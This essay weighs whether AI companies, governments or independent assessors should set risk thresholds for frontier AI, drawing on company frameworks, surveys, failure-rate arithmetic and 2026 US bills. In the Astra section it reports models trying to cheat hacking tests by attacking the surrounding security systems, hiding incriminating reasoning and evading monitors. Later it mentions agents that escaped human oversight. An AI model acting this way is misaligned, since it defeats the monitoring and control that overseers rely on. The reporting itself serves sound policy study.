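The companies also give different powers to the people who can object. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a periodic Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust need to give their own approval only if the company's case rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The trust can also demand an outside review, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At OpenAI,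 management, led by the chief executive, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Any employee can raise concerns, and a committee of the board can review decisions, but only the full board can overrule the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, the internal body must approve a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, before the model can go into broad use, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

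Some recent revisions have tightened developers' rules and others have loosened them. Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its rules. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches the critical levels, and the company now promises to protect its models better against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups.

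OpenAI's revision of April 2025 is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk". Now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. It also stopped treating persuasion as a separate category. OpenAI says in its change log that the "low" and "medium" levels had played no practical role. Any relaxation in response to a rival must be public, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and must leave OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's.

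Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Until then it had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Now it separates the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to by itself. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Its new duties include publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not fulfil. But it warns that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

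### Claude Opus 4

Thresholds are hardest to apply when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied the safeguards of its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which were stronger than those it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them.

The threshold was whether the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, but it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold either.

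Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It could no longer make that case, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. If the policy had required proof of danger first, the same doubt would not have triggered extra safeguards.

The arithmetic of the sepsis alarm applies here too. Suppose the staff had put the chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold at 20%. If leaving out necessary safeguards is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, they should add them at any probability above 10%. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the ratio is surely much higher than nine, so a much smaller probability would be enough. The safeguards were also a fairly small burden compared with shelving the model, though the model might occasionally refuse a biologist's harmless question. They included classifiers (separate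 programs that screen conversations for help with weapons), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who found ways round the protections, and better security against theft of the model.

This is good evidence for letting developers set the thresholds, because Anthropic accepted the burden of the safeguards before anyone had proved the model dangerous, and no state or federal law required it to. But the case was fairly easy, because the company could apply the safeguards and release the model on the same day.

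But on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it was concerned about large numbers of people getting past a public model's protections, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model hardly affected that risk. This may well be right, but someone outside the company could not easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard for this reason or because it would soon have to meet the standard.

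### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on 3 September.

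In this situation, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The September announcements use the 2025 definition of Critical and mention no new version. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as halting and as specifying a safeguard, and OpenAI interprets both terms.

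OpenAI did publish a good deal of evidence. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so they measured the models' own behaviour and don't predict how often either model would do this in ordinary use.

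Still, at 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about 85 of every 1,000 such tricks. OpenAI's other protections, including programs that watch for misuse, would presumably stop some of these. *Path to Astra* gives no required refusal rate, so a reader cannot tell whether a rate of 85% would also have been enough.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, which were one of the safeguards the release depended on, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it also decided that the finding was not serious enough to delay the release.

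### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most systematic criticism of the frameworks concerns their wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the work. The researchers gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

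Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders find it hard to examine. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

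The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. They measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same people at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management. The study came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the 34% score does not apply to Anthropic's current policy. These limits do little to weaken the finding on risk tolerance, which is easy to check against OpenAI's current text, where "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, similarly argues that the document is not much of a commitment because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

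Capability thresholds also have a problem that better wording alone would not fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and concludes that emerging practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established methods, or may even undermine them. The safety standard it mainly relies on defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability threshold includes neither, so someone still has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would succeed.

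Most of these thresholds also depend on a comparison, and companies use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. When either company argues that its model adds little to existing risk, it compares the model with what rivals have already released, and that baseline rises over time. Suppose that each new model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 5% compared with the model before it, an increase everyone regards as negligible. After ten releases, the chance is about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) what it was at the start. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

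### Conflict of interest

A developer that delays a model loses money and falls behind its rivals, but if the model contributes to a disaster, most of the victims will be other people. In terms of the earlier formula, the company may have the best estimate of the probability, but it bears much of the loss from a false alarm and only part of the harm from a miss. Even acting in good faith, it could therefore choose a threshold that serves its own interests better than the public's.

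Other high-risk industries employ people inside the company to resist commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found few such roles at the twelve AI companies they assessed. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Where such teams exist, the company can reorganise them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

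This shows that safety staff have little independence, but it does not show that a company released a model it believed to be unsafe. The Astra pauses are evidence on the other side. OpenAI says they caused great cost and delay, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. A company that cared only about speed would not have done this, but OpenAI had just broken into another firm's systems, so it also had its reputation to consider.

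### What the law leaves to developers

Two American states have passed laws requiring large developers to have a framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their framework and to cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

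Neither law specifies a capability or a test score at which a developer must hold a model back. California defines the catastrophes that a framework must address, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Those figures are far below OpenAI's "thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars". The state has therefore influenced which harms count, but the company still decides what likelihood of those harms is acceptable and how capable a model may become before it needs more protection.

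Companies have responded by writing separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that the company dropped from its main framework in 2025. Outside rules can apparently return a risk to a company's list after the company has removed it.

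Fining companies for breaking their own rules may encourage them to write vague rules to reduce their legal risk, unless the state also sets a minimum level of detail. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures" than a promise to pause at a specific test score.

### How developers reply

Developers answer the charge of vagueness by saying that precise rules have worked badly. Anthropic's early policy listed specific controls for each safety level and required testers to leave a sixfold margin between a model and the point of danger. The company later dropped the margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be, and it came to regard lists of controls for future models as too rigid. It had also required a full round of tests every three months, but found that its teams were rushing through them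 when they could have been improving their methods. These are reasonable grounds for changing a test but weaker grounds for leaving out a risk tolerance, because a tolerance does not depend on any particular test.

Anthropic defends moving limits by arguing that no single company can control the overall risk. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible but also convenient for developers, since each can make it about the others.

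Anthropic nevertheless writes that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must make a case for safety, and judge whether that case is adequate. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants a wider group to discuss risk thresholds. Both would keep developers central to testing, where they have real advantages, but neither argues that knowing a model well entitles a company to decide how much danger other people should accept from it.

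## The view that governments and the public should set the thresholds

Supporters of government thresholds argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable, even if someone else understands it better. Developers know their models best, but most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm are not its developer's customers, employees or shareholders.

Nobody can opt out of an epidemic or an attack on the power grid the way a patient can refuse an operation after hearing that it kills one patient in 200. The people who share these risks have to make one decision for everybody, usually through an elected government. Governments are also easier to hold to account than companies. Voters can remove a minister who accepted too much risk on their behalf, and courts can often demand an agency's reasons, whereas a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors.

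This argument covers only part of the decision. A vote cannot make an estimate of the risk more accurate, and a company may well make a better estimate than a ministry. But the company has no special knowledge of how to weigh a stranger's life against a delayed product. A threshold set legitimately can still be unwise, but people have a reason to accept it even if they would have chosen a different one.

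### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They borrow the idea of such thresholds from older industries. In British nuclear power, for example, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries have two such limits. Between them, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

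Yet Koessler and colleagues advise against approving or rejecting AI models on risk estimates alone. AI lacks accident records like aviation's, so the estimates rest mostly on expert judgement. For now, they advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also advise regulators to explore their own risk thresholds, which could guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

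This example uses invented numbers to show how a risk threshold might produce a capability threshold. A government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. Analysts then map the steps from a capability to the harm in a risk model, and estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. If the model raises each group's chance of success by p, the added risk without safeguards is about 20 × p, which reaches the limit when p is 1 in 200,000. If safeguards defeat 99% of the attempts, the added risk is 20 × 0.01 × p, and p can rise to 1 in 2,000. The model therefore needs safeguards once p passes 1 in 200,000, and better ones once p passes 1 in 2,000. Testers still have to work out which test scores correspond to those values.

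If 200 groups would try instead of 20, both capability thresholds should be ten times lower, and few people outside an intelligence agency have much idea which figure is closer. This is a practical reason to involve governments, because companies and regulators each have only part of the information the estimate needs. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while regulators have intelligence about malicious actors and weak points in society's defences.

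Choosing the limit itself is harder. Regulators elsewhere have used three methods:

- They look at the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving.
- They copy another industry or country.
- They compare costs and benefits.

The most common way to set a threshold is to copy an existing one, and many regulators allow the same yearly risk of death to an individual, 1 in a million. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. A government looking for a limit to copy for AI would therefore find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

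Few regulators seem to have weighed harms against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death. They took the ratio from aviation and used companies' revenues to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach would suit AI, because revenues may not reflect the value of a scientific advance. A regulator would also have to decide how much to consider the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when these figures are uncertain.

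The scope of a limit matters as much as its size. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which hardly changed the total. But if a government set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and so on, the total risk it allowed would grow every time it added a limit for a new danger.

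Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one stage of a scenario, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily keep the total below the limit, though whoever combines the estimates still can.

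### What experts and the public told the OECD

The largest study of opinion on these questions gives the legitimacy argument only partial support. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report a survey and a public consultation run with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. They invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements under 13 questions, which asked:

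- what qualities thresholds should have, how to define and justify them, what each type is for and how many there should be
- who should set them, who should contribute and who should check whether a system exceeds them
- when to check, what should follow if a system exceeds one, and which safeguards would be adequate
- what makes thresholds difficult to set, and how they should change as AI improves

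The ratings ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The averages on who should set thresholds were as follows.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

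Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most strongly with the one giving companies control. They also disagreed, much more mildly, with control by governments. This does not quite contradict Koessler and colleagues, since a regulator could make the final decision after listening to a panel. But the survey did not establish whose view prevails when the panel's members disagree, and NIST's joint responsibility leaves the same question open.

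The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54), that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They were much less sure how strictly to apply a risk threshold, and their average was 0 on whether a model that exceeds one should automatically be barred from release. Support for input from the public was fairly weak, at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions and 1.04 for the people most affected. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

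Private-sector respondents were less keen than the others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33). They also leaned slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70), which is the central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues.

Schuett and colleagues call the findings suggestive rather than authoritative. Most of the people they invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States. Every question was optional, and only about 127 people answered the one on who should set thresholds. Some statements were ambiguous, and no question covered whether thresholds are a good idea. The consultation, open from late July to 1 October 2024, was meant to collect views that the survey missed. It drew 45 participants, at least three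 of whom had also taken the survey, so it is very weak evidence of what the public thinks. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### A failure rate that the authorities choose

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage process in which public authorities make the value judgement and engineers do the measurement. First, an authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must stay within that limit. Engineers then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

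Levy and Perl argue that an authority cannot leave the limit for an AI system to the developer or work it out from the system's behaviour. They compare it to a speed limit. Drivers who obey one still have accidents, and society accepts some of those accidents so that people can get about. Once the limit is public, the people it affects can contest it, which they cannot do when a developer builds the same judgement into a product without announcing it.

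Their example is an automatic emergency brake for cars, with a budget of one failure in a billion hours. The regulator divides the budget among hazards according to how often a car meets them. If a car spends 10% of its time in glare and 1% with a scratched lens, and electrical noise in the sensor is always present, the regulator could allow 3 failures per billion hours of glare, 30 per billion hours with a scratched lens, and 0.4 per billion hours from noise. The total is 0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.4 = 1 failure per billion hours. Engineers would know exactly what to test, but the one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation, so the example skips the public debate that the proposal is supposed to start.

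The proposal resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them. Douglas's reply also applies here, because engineers still have to decide what counts as a failure and which photographs represent a scratched lens. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if the authority defines the conditions badly, the certificate will show that the system meets the wrong requirement. They also limit the certificate to failures that arise by chance, so it does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range.

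### How much testing a failure rate takes

Very low limits are hard to verify, whoever sets them. Suppose that a system fails at random with probability d in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − d)ⁿ, which for small d is close to e^(−dn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below d, testers need a run without failures so long that a system with rate d would have only a 5% chance of producing it. That happens when dn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The number of trials is therefore

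n ≈ 3 / d

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 / d.

Levy and Perl's method instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far any average of numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. The inequality applies very widely, but it does not account for how little results vary from trial to trial when failures are rare. If no failures occur, the method requires about 1.5 / d² trials for the same confidence.

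| Acceptable failure rate | Trials by the simple rule | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

A developer can easily run 3,000 automated trials of a chatbot. A hospital that wanted to show that its sepsis alarm causes no more than one avoidable death in 100,000 admissions would need 300,000 admissions without such a death, which would take ten years at 30,000 admissions a year. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly 3 billion hours.

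As Levy and Perl say, developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires, but the number is far more than anyone could test. To compensate for the shortage of failures, part of their method makes many slightly altered copies of a photograph, records how confident the software was in the wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to the results. The curve gives a probability of failure even if no copy caused one. The estimates can be good. In one comparison on a language model, the method put the share of correct results at 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

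Aviation applies its one-in-a-billion limit without testing each new part for 3 billion hours. Engineers assign each function a failure probability based on how critical it is. For software, they then rely on a strict development process, tracing every requirement through to the code and inspecting how the code works. Aircraft designers also duplicate critical equipment. Engineers can test whether a unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and if three such units fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours on average.

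According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under this process failed. That claim doesn't cover crashes caused by a wrong specification, against which certification offers little protection. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software pushed their noses down, as its designers had specified.

AI developers cannot easily copy these methods. Nobody can trace a requirement through billions of learned numbers the way an engineer traces it through code. Duplication also helps less, because three copies of one model will usually make the same mistake on the same input.

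AI tests often break the assumption that trials are independent. If testers write 3,000 harmful requests by rewording 30 originals, and each group of rewordings succeeds or fails together, they have run only 30 trials. If they find no failures, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%, rather than 0.1%. However, Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes to the wording. Attackers also search for an input that works and share it, so a failure that would occur once in a billion ordinary conversations could happen thousands of times in an afternoon. A model update also puts earlier results in doubt.

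Public authorities can therefore sensibly use this proposal for limits of around one in a thousand when a product has a well-defined job and its inputs vary naturally. For catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models, the calculation supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

### The dispute in Washington

In autumn 2026 the US Congress began to argue seriously about who should set the standards. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described talks on a bipartisan Senate bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws.

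On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, urging Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding and enforceable safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also want mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states set stricter rules. The signatories are unusually varied, and include Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Their main evidence is the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight. Those incidents are good evidence that companies' own controls failed, but weaker evidence that a government agency would have chosen better ones.

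Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar case three days earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He compared AI to social media, where in his view Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October. They would have NIST set standards for frontier models and update them as risks change (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. This would be a large change for NIST, whose framework is voluntary and contains no thresholds. Cantwell offered no legislative text and left the penalties for later. The White House and some Republicans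 in Congress preferred voluntary standards.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The letter's signatories wanted the opposite. If legitimacy comes from the people at risk, both have a point. A state's residents can claim the right to be more cautious than the country as a whole. But a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest state may in practice decide for the rest.

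Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the limits in California's SB 53, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but the bill gives a number only for severity. For probability it uses the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", which a company's lawyers could dispute for months.

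Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The episode shows that putting a threshold into law does not by itself end a developer's control over it.

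Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, appeared in November. It is unsigned and names no organisation behind it. Its main idea is a common hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish the scale within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, which federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check while the models were still in development.

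The precedents are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. They are useful guides to matching safeguards to hazards, but a laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling, while an AI developer has to infer from tests what its model can do. The hazard scale would in effect be a set of capability thresholds that the government chose, and officials would still have to decide how much risk should remain at each level.

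Two bills followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. MONITOR would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would have government evaluators test models inside the companies, both before internal use and before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, and require a set amount of human oversight of AI research.

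| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's principles | NIST | Government and outside groups | Undecided | Principles only |
| The unsigned framework | NIST with other federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Penalise companies that hide serious risks | Proposal only |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | Refuse approval for release | Introduced in the Senate |
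| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release, limit the pace of development | Discussion draft in the House |

Neither bill is law. A third, the FRONTIER Act, takes a lighter approach and relies on independent assessors. None of the three would override stronger state laws. SAFE was the only one with sponsors from both parties, and it had one Republican sponsor. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January unless they pass unusually quickly.

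As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "Unacceptably" leaves as much room for judgement as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but under SAFE an official would make that judgement and answer to Congress and the courts for the result.

### Objections and replies

Critics of government thresholds often start with the difficulty of measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework depend on things that do not exist yet, including certified assessors and metrics for loss of control and self-improving AI. The institute expected these to take years to develop. A law passed before then could require companies to pass tests that nobody knows how to run.

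Companies also lack reliable risk estimates, but they release models anyway. Poor measurement is a reason to be cautious about precise numerical limits, not a reason to prefer one decision-maker over another. Koessler and colleagues add that societies will find it hard to agree on how much risk to accept, so they should start discussing it before the estimates are ready. In the meantime, crossing a risk threshold could trigger extra tests or a report to the regulator instead of an automatic ban.

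Speed is a more serious difficulty. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. Tests for dangerous capabilities change so quickly that an agency that wrote them into its rules would soon be enforcing outdated ones. The best reply is to have the legislature set the number of deaths society will tolerate. That number should not change with each new model, so it can stay fixed for years, which is why Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds fairly future-proof. Capability thresholds and tests can then change quickly, as long as the regulator is able to check that they still keep the risk under that limit.

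Few people have the skills to assess these risks. A regulator that receives a company's risk estimate may have to produce its own, because the company has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that this would take much effort and skill. Regulators can make the work easier by requiring companies to set out their reasoning and evidence in full. They also already employ some people with relevant expertise. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help to design biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might know more about agents that deceive their operators. An agency with good weapons experts could still depend on a developer to explain how its model works, and might gradually adopt the developer's view of what is reasonable.

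Political pressure may be the hardest objection to answer, because it calls the legitimacy of government thresholds into question. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals has its own reason to accept too much risk. After an accident, it may instead ban things that do little harm. Officials can also change their minds and drop a threshold, as a commission did when it voted to rescind the four-fifths rule. Supporters can reply that companies change their thresholds too, and with less warning. A commission's vote is public, and its opponents can sue or campaign to reverse it. That is an advantage, but it won't help much if a dangerous model is released before they succeed.

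A government may also represent only some of the people at risk. Koessler and colleagues note that harm from a frontier model could occur anywhere, so a limit may have to count deaths worldwide. An American regulator answers to American voters, but if people who bear a risk should have a say in it, someone in Lagos has as good a claim as someone in Ohio. None of the bills gives people in Lagos a say. The experts in the OECD survey favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), but an agreement between governments would be slower still.

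### More than consultation

An agency can decide for the public with little public input. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, demanded that affected communities have more than a consultative role. This goes well beyond NIST's advice to consult them "as necessary". An agency that only consults people can let them speak at a hearing and then ignore them. A larger role could mean seats on the body that sets the threshold, votes, or the power to reject a system.

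Regulators in other industries have mostly consulted the public without letting it decide the thresholds. The US nuclear regulator did this when it set its safety goals in the early 1980s. Some regulators set stricter thresholds to protect vulnerable people, but don't give them a vote. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet tighter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons.

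Some OECD respondents gave the usual argument against a larger public role, that most people know too little about the technology. This is a good reason not to have them design tests, but weighing a missed case against a false alarm takes a different kind of knowledge. A former sepsis patient may understand better than an engineer how a six-hour delay in treatment affects a patient. She would still need help with the numbers, since few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

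Representing everyone affected is harder. The hospital could give former patients two of the seven votes on its safety committee, but people who have survived sepsis may care more about missed cases than patients who took unnecessary antibiotics do. A veto has a similar bias, because it protects people from the harm a new system might do, while the patients the system would have saved usually don't know who they are and so cannot vote for it.

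## The view that independent assessors should choose the metrics and judge the results

Supporters of independent assessment want an outside specialist with no stake in the result to judge whether an AI system was tested properly. Former patients on a hospital's safety committee, for example, can say how bad it is to miss a case of sepsis, but they need someone else to tell them whether the test behind a sepsis alarm's sensitivity figure was any good. The company that makes the alarm wants to sell it, and a health ministry may employ nobody who has ever tested such software.

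An assessor working inside a developer's offices can run tests that an ordinary account doesn't allow, such as on a model that almost never refuses. It has less reason than the developer to read a borderline result favourably, and it can change its methods without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule. If it works for several developers, it may also notice that one company's virology test is much easier than another's.

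The most detailed plan for such a system is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would license assessors as "independent verification organizations". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte wanted to focus oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

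### Keeping the rules and judging the rules

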